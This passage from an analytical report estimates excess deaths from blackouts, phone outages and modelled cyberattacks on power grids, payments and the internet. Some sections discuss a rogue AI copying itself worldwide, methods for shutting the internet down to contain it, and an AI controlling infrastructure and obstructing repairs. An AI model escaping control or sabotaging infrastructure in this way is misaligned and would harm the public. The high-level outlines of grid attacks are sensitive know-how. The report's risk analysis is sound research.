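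A fallback helps only if it doesn't depend on whatever has broken. In Lille the new number worked because it used another company's network, while the published ten-digit numbers failed along with the old ones. Telstra was working normally when Optus failed in 2025, but Telstra had a large outage in July 2026. The outage affected about 45% of calls and data at its peak, and 604 emergency calls encountered an error, according to evidence quoted in The Nationals' *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*, a press release from an opposition party. The outage also stopped trains and disrupted payment terminals at as many as 80,000 businesses. If both companies had failed on the same day, far fewer callers would have had another network to connect to.

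Every country described here kept some working alternative, even if only radio, so none of these outages shows what the death rate would be if every alternative failed.

### Deaths that nobody looked for

People found the deaths in Australia by checking on callers from a list of phone numbers whose emergency calls had failed. That list took time to compile, and Optus initially told the government about no more than ten calls, according to Chisholm. No such list exists for the Microsoft outage. If a patient died because her doctor couldn't open an email containing a test result, her family might never learn about the email.

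Such cases would show up in excess deaths only if there were many of them. About 1,800 people die in the United Kingdom on an ordinary day, and that number typically varies by about 42 by chance. An extra 50 deaths on the day of the Microsoft outage would be more than 20 times the toll linked to Optus, but they wouldn't stand out. The absence of reported deaths therefore makes it unlikely that the outage killed thousands of people in Britain, but it is very weak evidence against a toll of 20.

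Researchers could learn more from shutdowns that happen repeatedly. Iraq has often switched off its internet for a few hours on the mornings of national school exams to stop cheating. Phone calls generally keep working, and the timing is unrelated to wars or disasters. About 570 people die in Iraq on an ordinary day, so 20 exam days would normally have about 11,400 deaths, give or take 107. A 3% rise compared with similar days without exams would probably be visible, but a 1% rise would not. Such a study would measure only the effect of losing internet access for a few hours, usually with advance notice from the government that lets people prepare.

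## Excess deaths in long power cuts

A power cut stops phones, card payments and internet connections, so it has many of the same effects as a severe digital disruption would. Researchers have estimated excess deaths in several large blackouts, but apparently nobody has done so for an internet failure. The blackout estimates are roughly 3 to 70 times the official death counts.

A power cut also stops heating, air conditioning, lifts, water pumps and breathing machines, all of which can keep working when only the internet fails. Death rates from blackouts are therefore probably too high for a digital disruption that leaves the power on. Hospital patients may be an exception, because ransomware blocks access to medical records even when the power is on. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that generators kept records and diagnostic services available in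 many hospitals during the country's 2025 blackout.

### How the internet and the power grid depend on each other

Every router, phone mast and data centre needs electricity. Large data centres usually have generators, but many phone masts have only batteries. Castro-Delgado and colleagues write that in Spain, mobile coverage depended on how long each mast could run without the grid, and people in some areas couldn't reach 112, the emergency number. Landlines helped less than they once would have because optical fibre, which doesn't carry power, is replacing the copper lines that can power a simple phone.

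One grid failure can affect a lot of the internet. All the generators in a synchronous grid turn in step, so a fault in one place can bring down the whole area. *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (Abdu Jyothi, 2023) mapped 43 of these grids and found that fewer than ten of them contain nearly 65% of the internet's public components, such as routers and the exchanges where networks meet. Amazon's cloud had 87 zones that were supposed to fail independently, but only 19 were independent after allowing for shared grids. Backup generators would keep many data centres running for a while, so these figures matter more in a blackout that outlasts their fuel.

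The grid depends much less on the public internet. Grid companies mostly send control signals over their own networks, and the devices that disconnect a damaged power line respond to local measurements. The hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine had to get into the grid companies' own systems. If the public internet failed, the power would therefore probably stay on at first. But grid companies also use the internet to get weather forecasts, trade electricity, order parts and send out repair crews, so a failure lasting weeks could make ordinary faults slower to fix. If the power then went off too, engineers would have to restart the grid with fewer ways to reach one another.

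### The New York blackout of August 2003

Software can also contribute to a blackout without an attack. Abdu Jyothi writes that investigators traced the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which affected 55 million people, to a bug in an alarm system. New York City lost power at about 4:10 p.m. on 14 August, when the temperature was above 32 degrees Celsius. Power returned to some neighbourhoods by early the next morning and to the whole city by that evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

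New York City reported six deaths in the August 2003 blackout, mostly from carbon monoxide poisoning (Simply Statistics, *The power of power*, 2012). *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated about 90. It compared deaths on the two days of the blackout with the number expected from the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season, day of the week and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (95% range 28% to 287%), and deaths from other causes, mainly disease, rose by 25% (12% to 41%).

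Disease caused far more of the extra deaths than accidents did, although accidental deaths rose by a larger percentage. Deaths rose by 28% overall, which implies that about 320 people would have died in those two days anyway. Together, the percentages suggest that disease caused nearly 80 of the extra deaths and accidents only about 11. The range for disease alone is about 37 to 126 deaths.

Anderson and Bell found that the risk of death stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August after the blackout. If the blackout had only brought forward the deaths of people who would have died within days, the risk should have fallen below normal afterwards.

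Nobody knows exactly why those people died. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists the researchers' suggested causes, including heat, climbing stairs because the lifts had stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. Pumps also stopped supplying drinking water in buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. A digital disruption could close pharmacies and delay ambulances, but most lifts and pumps would presumably keep working.

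### The Texas blackout of February 2021

In February 2021, a severe winter storm disabled power plants and gas supplies in Texas. The state's grid has few connections to neighbouring grids, so it couldn't import enough electricity. In a survey for the University of Houston's *Winter Storm 2021 and the Lifting of COVID-19 Restrictions in Texas*, 69% of Texans said they had lost power, for an average of 42 hours.

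The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm. It included a death only if a medical certifier had verified the link (Texas DSHS (2021)). Insurance Journal (2022) lists the causes:

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Exposure to cold | 161 |
| Existing illness that got worse | 25 |
| Road accidents | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

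The 25 deaths from existing illness included people who lost dialysis, oxygen or equipment that kept them alive, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm*. The carbon monoxide came from generators, grills and cars that people ran in enclosed spaces. More than 1,400 Texans needed treatment for carbon monoxide poisoning (Hanchey, Jiva and colleagues, 2023, *Mortality Surveillance During Winter Storm Uri, United States*), which is more than 70 for each person who died of it.

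BuzzFeed News used a statistical model of weekly deaths, excluding those from COVID-19, and estimated that 702 more people than expected died in the week of the worst outages, with a range of 426 to 978. Ariel Karlinsky, an economist who studies excess deaths, later put the total at 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022).

The death of Julius Gonzales, who was 80, shows how the official count could miss so many people. He drove to his dialysis appointment and found the clinic closed because it had no power. He went home to a freezing house and died early the next morning. His death certificate listed cardiovascular disease, and the county's chief medical examiner told BuzzFeed News that nobody had mentioned the other circumstances to his investigators. In another county, after a reporter called, an examiner changed the recorded cause of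 death for an 89-year-old woman whose oxygen supply had been off for about 18 hours.

The health department replied that its figure is a count and the higher ones are statistical exercises. The higher figures also include deaths from the storm itself, but Karlinsky argues that the blackout caused most of them, because neighbouring states had bad weather without a similar rise in deaths. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because homes in colder states may be better insulated, and the same percentage rise would be harder to detect in a state with fewer people.

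### Puerto Rico's disputed death toll

After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, some homes had no electricity for months. The early official count of 64 deaths was low partly because the island's forensic institute had to confirm every death. Bodies had to be taken to San Juan, or an examiner had to travel to them, while many roads were damaged.

The later estimate of 2,975 excess deaths came from death records. George Washington University's *Statement Issued by Milken Institute School of Public Health* (2018) explains that the researchers compared the deaths with historical patterns and adjusted for age, sex, socioeconomic status and migration. The estimate covers September 2017 to February 2018 and has a range of 2,658 to 3,290, according to the summary that Latino Rebels reprinted.

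Migration matters because the population fell by about 280,000 during those months, and fewer people should mean fewer deaths. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* found only 1,650 more deaths than in the same months a year earlier, but that figure isn't adjusted for the smaller population. If the population was 4% smaller on average, the adjustment would add at most 700 deaths. The true adjustment would be smaller, because the people who left tended to be young and therefore less likely to die.

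The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households in person. It estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of December, with a range of 793 to 8,498. The range is wide because the households reported only 38 deaths after the hurricane. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, since nobody was left to report their deaths. Adjusting for them raised the estimate to 5,740.

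The two main estimates are consistent, because 2,975 is well inside the survey's range. The university's figure is the better estimate of deaths, since it is based on the records of everyone who died rather than a sample. The survey is more useful for finding out what went wrong. By the end of December, the average household had gone 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile coverage. About 14% of households had trouble getting medicines, and nearly 10% had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity. In the most remote areas, about 9% could not reach the emergency services by phone.

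### Spain and Portugal in April 2025

The Iberian blackout on 28 April 2025 is especially useful for studying excess deaths because there was no storm, heatwave or cold spell. It started at 12:33 p.m. and lasted about ten hours for some 55 million people. An interaction between power oscillations and voltage problems caused it, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*. Spain's grid operator ruled out a cyberattack the next day.

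Officials confirmed that the 2025 Iberian blackout killed seven people in Spain and one in Portugal. Carbon monoxide and fires killed four of the eight, and a woman in Valencia who depended on a ventilator died after it lost power. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for deaths beyond these eight. They built three statistical models from 15 years of daily deaths in 22 regions, tested them on the early months of 2025 and used the most accurate one to estimate how many people would have died without the blackout. The model accounted for temperature, public holidays and the pandemic.

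Spain had an estimated 167 more deaths than expected over three days (range 28 to 300), nearly all on the two days after the blackout. Over the full week, the estimate fell to 72, and the range included zero. Portugal had no clear rise over either period.

The excess may have shrunk because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The three-day rise may also have been partly chance. Spain's monitoring system estimated 147 extra deaths against 3,483 expected, with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, compared this with 162 similar three-day periods in other years and found an excess at least as large in 12 of them, or about one in 14. They concluded that it wasn't clear whether the blackout was responsible.

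The two studies counted largely the same deaths, so their similar totals of 147 and 167 confirm each other less than independent counts would. The studies also differ on where the rise was clearest, with one finding it among people aged 65 to 84 and the other among women over 84.

The blackout also delayed the counting of deaths, because civil registries stopped sending death notifications to the monitoring system for a few days. The missing records arrived later, but during a longer digital disruption, a government might not know for weeks how many people were dying.

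### Deaths per million person-days

New York's outage lasted about 29 hours at most, which is 9.7 million person-days for eight million people. The 90 deaths therefore work out to about 9 per million person-days, rather than the 5.6 given by counting the outage as two full days. The rate was probably higher, because some neighbourhoods got power back much sooner.

The Texas survey covered counties with about 27 million people. If 69% of them lost power for an average of 42 hours, they spent about 33 million person-days without it. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* cites 227 million customer-hours of lost service. Most customers are households, so at 2.5 people per customer that would be 24 million person-days. The rate is 22 excess deaths per million person-days by the first method and 30 by the second.

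In Puerto Rico, 3.4 million people without power for 84 days comes to 286 million person-days. Mainland Spain has about 45 million people, so a ten-hour power cut there comes to 19 million person-days. The table uses the survey method for Texas.

| Blackout | Excess deaths | Person-days without power | Excess deaths per million person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | About 90 | 9.7 million at most | At least 9 |
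| Texas, 2021 | 702 (426 to 978) | 33 million | 22 (13 to 30) |
| Puerto Rico, 2017, survey | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) | 286 million | 16 (3 to 30) |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18, death records | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) | More than 286 million | About 10 or less |
| Spain, 2025 | 167 (28 to 300) | 19 million | 9 (1.5 to 16) |

The ranges include uncertainty in the number of deaths but not in the length of the outages. The death-records estimate for Puerto Rico covers two more months than the survey's, and many homes still had no power in those extra months, so the true rate is lower than 10.

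About 21 in every million people die on an ordinary day. An extra 9 deaths per million per day therefore raises the risk of death by around 40% while the power is off, and the Texas rate roughly doubles it.

These rates are less reliable for outages of a very different length. In Spain, most of the extra deaths came after the power was back. If the shock of the first few hours caused them, a ten-day blackout would not have killed 24 times as many people. In Puerto Rico, however, Kishore and colleagues found that the death rate was still high at the end of December, more than three months after the hurricane, which suggests that the danger can last.

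### What the weather and storm damage add

Most long power cuts in the United States happen during severe weather, according to *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability*, so their effects are hard to separate. Some deaths in Texas, such as the 22 in road accidents caused by icy roads, would have happened even if the power had stayed on. But many of the people who died of cold would presumably have survived in a heated home, so the weather and the power cut were both necessary causes of their deaths.

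Nursing homes allow a better comparison, because some lose power and others keep it during the same storm. After Hurricane Irma hit Florida in 2017, residents of homes that lost power had about 25% higher odds of dying within seven days than residents of homes that kept it, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. Over 30 days, their odds were about 12% higher. If the extra deaths had stopped after a week, the 30-day increase would have been about 6%, so the harm probably continued.

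The Texas storm had a similar effect. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compared 231 nursing homes that lost power or water with more than 900 that didn't. The death rate was 0.13 percentage points higher (range 0.03 to 0.23) in the homes that lost power or water. Those homes may also have been in places where the storm was worse, but these studies are still stronger evidence than a comparison between Texas and its neighbours.

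The hazards also depend on the season and the time of day. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite increases in deaths of 2% to 6% after smaller outages in New York and 11% after a typhoon cut off power in Tokyo in 2019. But *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that power cuts in the Tokyo area had little effect on deaths.

Spain's blackout, in mild weather, had a rate of about 9, while Texas's, in freezing weather, had a rate of at least 22. Cold probably explains much of the gap, but the ranges overlap, so the true difference could be small. New York's blackout, in hot weather, had about the same rate as Spain's, but the estimate for Spain is too uncertain to rule out an effect of heat.

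### Which deaths would still happen with the power on

If a digital disruption left the power on, people would have no reason to run generators indoors or light their homes with candles, and their heaters, fans and ventilators would mostly keep working. Indoor generators, candles and the loss of this equipment account for most of the officially recorded deaths in Texas and more than half of those in Spain and Portugal.

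Delayed care can happen even in hospitals that have power. In Puerto Rico, families blamed delayed or interrupted care for about a third of all deaths after the hurricane. The death rate had risen by 62%, so excess deaths made up about 38% of the total. If the families were right, delayed care could explain most of the excess. However, Kishore and colleagues couldn't check the families' accounts, and some of the delays came from blocked roads or clinics without electricity, which a digital disruption wouldn't cause.

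Earlier estimates for separate services give a rough check. The rate was about 0.8 deaths per million person-days when hospitals lost their computers and 2.7 when every emergency call failed. Patients already in hospital don't need to call an ambulance, so the two rates mostly cover different people and can be added to give 3.5. This is well below the 9 estimated for New York and Spain, as expected if losing electricity is worse than losing digital services alone.

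A rate between 3.5 and 9 therefore seems reasonable for a disruption of a day or two that stopped both hospital computers and emergency calls but left the power on. The lower figure leaves out people who couldn't get medicines or dialysis, and its emergency-call component is based on only six deaths in France. The upper figure includes deaths that only a power cut would cause. The true rate could still be below 3.5, because the data from Spain would fit a rate as low as 1.5. If an attack also cut off electricity to 100 million people, the blackout rates would apply to them directly, and the number of deaths would depend heavily on the season.

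## Scenario models of a large digital disruption

Most models of a digital disruption larger than any on record estimate its cost in money, not deaths. Insurers need to know how much they might have to pay, and dollars make disasters easy to compare. But some of the scenarios also include how many people would lose power and for how long, so readers can apply the death rates from past blackouts to them.

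### A day without the internet

A day without the internet would cost the world $43 billion, according to GovTech's *How much would it cost worldwide to lose the Internet* (2023). The security firm AtlasVPN calculated this figure with NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, an online calculator that uses public statistics on each country's economic output and digital economy. NetBlocks, which monitors internet shutdowns, calls the results "rough estimates".

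The figures for individual countries are odd. GovTech writes that the American and Chinese economies would nearly halt, but the estimated American loss is $11 billion, only about 15% of the country's daily output. Britain would lose about 40% of its daily output and Canada about 10%. Britain presumably doesn't depend on the internet four times as much as Canada, so the gap probably comes from the statistics behind the calculator.

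Multiplying $43 billion by ten wouldn't give a reliable cost for ten days either. Some losses shrink with time because people make the purchases they had delayed, while others grow. The Star's *Why power outages do more economic damage than we think* (2026) describes an analysis in which RMI, a clean energy organisation, argues that losses compound as a power cut continues because food and medicine spoil and transport problems spread beyond the affected area.

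The calculation estimates financial losses, which would be a poor guide to deaths. An hour without online advertising costs far more money than an hour without emergency calls, but losing emergency calls is more dangerous.

### A week without power for 100 million people

Matthew van der Merwe of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, estimated in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026) that a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times, more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused roughly 140,000 person-days of lost power, and the resulting ratio of 5,000 is broadly consistent with that figure.

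Attackers could physically damage important equipment, or trigger a blackout that spreads by itself and then stop engineers from ending it. Van der Merwe found no single technical step that makes either plan hard. The main difficulty is organising people with different skills to attack dozens or hundreds of targets. The most capable governments may already be able to do this, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside a war.

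Van der Merwe gives no death toll, but the scenario has enough detail to estimate one. A week without power for 100 million people is 700 million person-days. At the rate from New York's 2003 blackout, at least 9 excess deaths per million person-days, about 6,300 people would die. If that blackout is counted as two full days, the rate falls to 5.6 and the estimate to about 3,900. The table starts from the higher figure and changes one assumption at a time.

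| Assumption | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| 100 million people, seven days, 9 deaths per million person-days | 6,300 |
| Rate of 1.5, the bottom of the range for Spain | 1,050 |
| Rate of 5.6 | 3,900 |
| Half the people get power back after three days | 4,500 |
| The rate doubles after the third day | 9,900 |
| The blackout lasts two weeks | 12,600 |
| Freezing weather, with the Texas rate of 22 | 15,400 |

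A cold spell would cause more deaths than a second week without power. The death rate might also rise by more than the increase used in the table, because New York's blackout ended before most people ran out of food or medicine. But people could drive out of the affected area, and the rest of the country could send help.

If the attack stopped hospital computers and emergency calls for the same 100 million people but left the power on, the rate of 3.5 estimated earlier would give about 2,450 deaths.

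A toll of 6,300 would be easy to detect, because about 17,500 people in an American population of this size die in an ordinary week, and that number typically varies by only about 130 by chance. Officials might still attribute only a few hundred of the deaths to the blackout.

### Lloyd's version of an attack on the grid

The London insurance market Lloyd's published a similar scenario, *Business Blackout*, a decade earlier (2015). In it, hackers spend months getting into the control rooms of American power plants, then attack in July, when demand for electricity is high. They rapidly connect and disconnect generators that are out of step with the grid, as engineers did in the Aurora test. Protective devices stop the attack at 57% of the control rooms, but the hackers still damage 50 generators and cut power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC.

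Lloyd's calculated how quickly power would return in three versions of the attack. The last column of the table applies New York's rate of 9, which suits a summer blackout in a region that includes New York.

| Version | Generators damaged | Average days without power | Lost output over five years | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 50 | 3.8 | $243 billion | 3,200 |
| Middle | 50 | 8.1 | $544 billion | 6,800 |
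| Extreme | 100 | 13.8 | $1,024 billion | 11,600 |

Lloyd's gives its main results in dollars, but it also describes several ways people would die or fall ill. Older people suffer from the heat, and many die in nursing homes. Hospital generators fail. A chemical plant loses its power and its backup generator and contaminates a local water supply, and 10,000 people need treatment. Emergency call centres keep running on diesel generators, but most people can't call them because their phones don't work.

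The middle version is about the same size as GovAI's scenario, at 750 million person-days, but its cost is more than five times as high, mostly because Lloyd's $544 billion estimate includes knock-on losses over five years. Businesses directly lose about $130 billion in sales, which is close to GovAI's figure. The estimated cost of the same blackout can therefore be about $100 billion or $500 billion, depending on which losses are counted, with no change in the number of deaths.

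### A failure of the payments system

The most expensive of these scenarios, a cyberattack on a major payments system, has no obvious connection to deaths. Lloyd's (2023) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that it would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the worst.

The $3.5 trillion is an average weighted by probability, so it mostly reflects the mildest version. Lloyd's gives that version a 3.32% chance within five years but also calls it a one-in-30-year event, which would mean a chance of about 3.3% in a single year, or roughly 16% in five. The press release probably labels annual probabilities as five-year ones.

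A payments failure could kill people who can't buy food or medicine. But the goods would still exist and lorries would still deliver them, so shopkeepers could give credit to customers they know, and a government could order pharmacies to hand over insulin and settle the bill later. The number of deaths would depend mainly on how quickly shops and officials agreed to let people have goods before paying, which the economic model doesn't cover.

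### How one failure causes many others

Damage to 50 generators could cut off 93 million people because failures can cascade through a grid. A grid has to produce as much electricity as its customers use. When a generator stops, the others briefly slow down, and if they slow too much, protective devices disconnect them to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. Power lines can fail in a similar way. When one disconnects, its electricity moves to others that may already be near their limits.

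If each failure causes half another failure on average, one broken generator leads to half a failure, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the expected total is two, including the generator. If each failure causes 0.9 others, the total rises to ten, and at 0.99 it is 100. At one or more, the failures can keep spreading until something separates the working part of the grid from the rest. A grid under heavy load is closer to that point, so a fault that would do little harm on a mild April night can black out several states on a hot July afternoon.

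A cascade spreads a blackout over a wide area but doesn't necessarily prolong it. The protective devices that spread the blackout also protect equipment from damage, so engineers can restart it. Spain's 2025 blackout affected nearly the whole country but lasted only about ten hours. An attacker who wanted a week without power would have to break equipment or keep interrupting the repairs.

Failures also spread from the grid to other services. Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Integrated Infrastructure Cyber Resiliency in Society* (2020) describes a large power cut that disrupts airports, railways and seaports. Some services depend on each other in a loop. A hospital's generator needs diesel, the diesel depot needs electricity for its pumps, and the repair crew needs diesel to reach the broken power line. A few days' fuel stored at each place would last through a short blackout, but in a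 long one the hospital and the crew could both run out.

### Shutting down the internet on purpose

Governments might one day consider disrupting the internet themselves. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked whether the United States could shut down the global internet to stop a dangerous AI that had copied itself around the world. Vermeer, who also worked on RAND's extinction study, considered three methods.

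One way to disrupt the internet is to persuade or force the largest network operators to withdraw their routing announcements. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but many of these operators are outside the United States, and monitoring systems might reverse the change automatically.

Another is to shut down the root servers at the top of the domain name system. Nine of their 12 operators have headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Many computers keep copies of the servers' information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also avoid the name system by using numerical addresses.

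The third is to disconnect cables and the buildings where networks exchange traffic. The world has more than 1,500 of these exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks nobody could disconnect all of them quickly, but disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

An attacker who wanted to take down the whole internet would face many of the same obstacles, so a complete and lasting global failure is harder to cause than a severe one.

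Vermeer expects a shutdown without preparation to cause "massive economic harm" and significant harm to people's well-being, but doesn't estimate deaths. If the shutdown stopped hospital computers and emergency calls throughout the United States while the power stayed on, the earlier range of 3.5 to 9 deaths per million person-days would give roughly 1,200 to 3,100 deaths a day. The toll would be much lower if emergency calls and hospital records ran on networks that the shutdown didn't reach. Unlike the victims of an attack, a government planning a shutdown could try to protect those networks in advance.

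The benefits are also doubtful. A shutdown would contain the AI at best, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without the internet.

### The 22,000 planes in the air

In an article, Guillaume Thierry, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Bangor University, asks what would happen if an AI shut down air traffic control globally "or simply" crashed every plane in flight. He gives a figure of 22,000 planes, without a source, and puts the potential death toll at several million. He presents the two events as alternatives, rather than claiming that losing air traffic control would bring down every plane, and doesn't explain how an AI would cause either.

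The number looks too high for airliners. Airlines carry about five billion passengers a year, or nearly 14 million a day. If the average flight lasts two and a half hours, about 1.4 million people are in the air at once. Crashing every airliner in flight would therefore kill more than a million people, but probably not several million.

Losing air traffic control wouldn't make planes crash, because pilots fly them and controllers only tell pilots where to go. If the radio fails, pilots follow standard rules for which route and height to keep, and airliners carry spare fuel to reach another airport. Airliners also have a collision warning system that communicates directly with nearby planes, without help from the ground, and directs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

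Real failures support this. In 2014 a contractor set fire to equipment at an air traffic control centre near Chicago that handled some of the busiest airspace in the United States. Neighbouring centres took over, and no planes crashed. During the November 2026 ground stop, every flight already in the air was accounted for despite gaps in radar and communications.

A worldwide failure could plausibly cause a few midair collisions. In 2002 two planes collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. The Swiss control centre responsible for them was carrying out maintenance that had reduced its radar functions and cut its main phone lines, and a single controller was handling the traffic. The planes' own warning system told one crew to climb, but the controller had told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. Five collisions, each between two airliners with 150 people on each plane,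 would kill 1,500 people, about a thousandth of those in the air.

To crash all the planes, an attacker would have to interfere with their onboard flight controls. The 737 MAX accidents show that faulty software can interfere with a plane's controls, but those crashes happened more than four months apart and involved a single model. An attacker would need to break into many models at once and stop pilots from switching off the affected systems.

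### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

Campaigners for a better-protected grid sometimes say that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year of losing it. Secure the Grid's *Grid Vulnerability Assessment* (2024) makes the less specific claim that a 30-day national blackout would be enough to "kill vast swaths of the population".

The 90% figure comes from a novel. At a congressional hearing in July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described an unpublished book, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which an enemy explodes a nuclear weapon high above the United States. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids. A year later, 90% of Americans are dead. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a commission that Congress created to study such attacks, replied that it was in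 the correct range. In 2017, Graham and Peter Pry, the commission's chief of staff, gave Congress the same figure in written testimony.

In 2008, Graham reasoned that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could probably survive in a basically rural economy. That is close to the American population in 1860. But in 1900 the country had 76 million people, and hardly any of their homes had electricity. Neither year is a good guide, because Americans then had horses, hand pumps and farming skills that most Americans now lack. Even if 76 million survived, nearly 80% of today's population would die. The claim depends much less on which year we compare with than on the assumption that, for a year, nobody restores the power or brings in enough food.

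Death rates in real blackouts have been far below the rate needed to kill 90% of people in a year, which is about 6,300 deaths a day per million survivors if the rate is steady. The Texas blackout caused 22 excess deaths per million people per day. After Hurricane Maria, the average household in Puerto Rico lost power and running water for more than two months, and fewer than one person in 1,000 died as a result over about six months. Puerto Rico got help from the mainland, though, and in a nationwide blackout the United States would need help from other countries.

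Secure the Grid's 30-day blackout would amount to about 10 billion person-days. The New York rate gives 92,000 deaths and the Texas rate gives 224,000, both less than 0.1% of the population. Those rates could be much too low for the fourth week. Secure the Grid assumes that every service that depends on electricity has stopped, but many hospitals and water companies have generators, which would keep some of them running as long as they could get fuel.

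A cyberattack would probably do less damage than the attack in the novel, because it would leave most cars, tractors and radios working. Even a nuclear attack might be less destructive than Forstchen imagined. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and notes that ordinary buildings would partly shield the electronics inside. But the grid is more vulnerable than a laptop, because its long cables pick up more of the energy.

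### Food after a global loss of industry

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation, studies a larger disaster in which most of the world loses electricity and the industry that depends on it. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), by Moersdorf and colleagues, including ALLFED researchers, estimates how harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would change without new supplies of fertiliser, pesticide and fuel.

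The statistical model compares yields in places where farmers use more or less of these supplies, accounting for differences such as climate. In the year after the simulated disaster, when farmers could still ration existing stocks, yields fell by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks had run out, yields fell by 35% to 48%. Some parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia lost up to 75%, while most African countries lost less because their farmers already use less fertiliser and machinery.

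The study estimates crop losses but not deaths. Losing 40% of the harvest wouldn't necessarily starve 40% of people, because more than a third of the calories in the world's crops go to farm animals, and people could eat some of that grain instead. But the grain would have to reach them, and a city of ten million people eats several thousand tonnes of food a day. Without lorries, trains or working ports, the city could starve even if there were plenty of grain a few hundred kilometres away.

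ALLFED's researchers have argued that nearly everyone could survive even a global loss of industry if people adapted quickly, for example by using animals for farm work and transport. Their claim is about what is physically possible, and achieving it would depend on governments cooperating and on people learning what to do when most communications have failed.

Even if people mostly prevented a famine and only one person in 100 starved, about 80 million of the world's eight billion people would die. But an internet failure that left electricity, fuel and fertiliser factories working wouldn't create the conditions in ALLFED's model. Although it could disrupt orders and deliveries for weeks, farmers could still grow and harvest most of their crops.

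### What would have to happen for millions to die

At the New York rate, a million deaths would take about 111 billion person-days without power. All 340 million Americans would have to go without it for almost 11 months, or everyone in the world for about two weeks. The worldwide figure is especially rough, because several hundred million people already have no electricity and others are used to frequent power cuts.

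A disaster in one country could kill millions sooner only if the daily death rate rose far above anything measured in a blackout, most likely because people lacked water or food. People usually die after several days without water and after weeks or months without food. If 1% of the 100 million people in GovAI's scenario died because they had nothing safe to drink, the toll would be a million instead of a few thousand. But when taps ran dry in Puerto Rico, people used bottled water, tankers and streams, though some fell ill. A million people would die of thirst or contaminated water in a week only if both the tap water and nearly every substitute failed.

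The size of the affected area matters because help comes from outside it. Neighbouring states could send tankers and food to one blacked-out city, but in a nationwide blackout they would have no power either and couldn't supply the rest of the country.

A large digital disruption would last longest if it damaged physical equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances, can weigh hundreds of tonnes and often take more than two years to deliver. Damaged data is usually quicker to replace. After the NotPetya malware wiped much of the shipping company Maersk's computer network in 2017, its staff reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. But Maersk could buy new machines and fly in staff because most of the world was working normally.

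An attacker could also cause damage faster than people can repair it. Secure the Grid warns that someone could attack transformers again after engineers fix them. In the scenario for a RAND exercise, AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power supplies, so the AI could presumably have interfered with repair crews directly. People would probably respond by disconnecting equipment from the network and running it by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015.

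People who predict millions of deaths often show that an attack is possible and then assume the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the original failure, its spread and the failure of recovery each need a separate explanation. For example, good evidence that hackers can break a generator is little help in judging whether a country could distribute drinking water without electricity.

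### California's threshold for a catastrophe

California law sets the threshold for a catastrophe far below a million deaths. Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The $100 billion attack in GovAI's scenario would cost 100 times the financial threshold, and its estimated 6,300 deaths would be more than 120 times the threshold for deaths and injuries.

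A blackout would probably cause 50 deaths or serious injuries before it caused $1 billion in property damage. In GovAI's scenario, a blackout costs about $143 for each person-day without power, so a $1 billion blackout would be about seven million person-days. At the New York rate, about 63 people would die, so the two thresholds would roughly match if the law counted all costs. But it counts only damage to property or its loss, and much of a blackout's cost is lost business. At the same death rate, a power cut affecting New York's eight million people would cause 50 deaths in about 17 hours.

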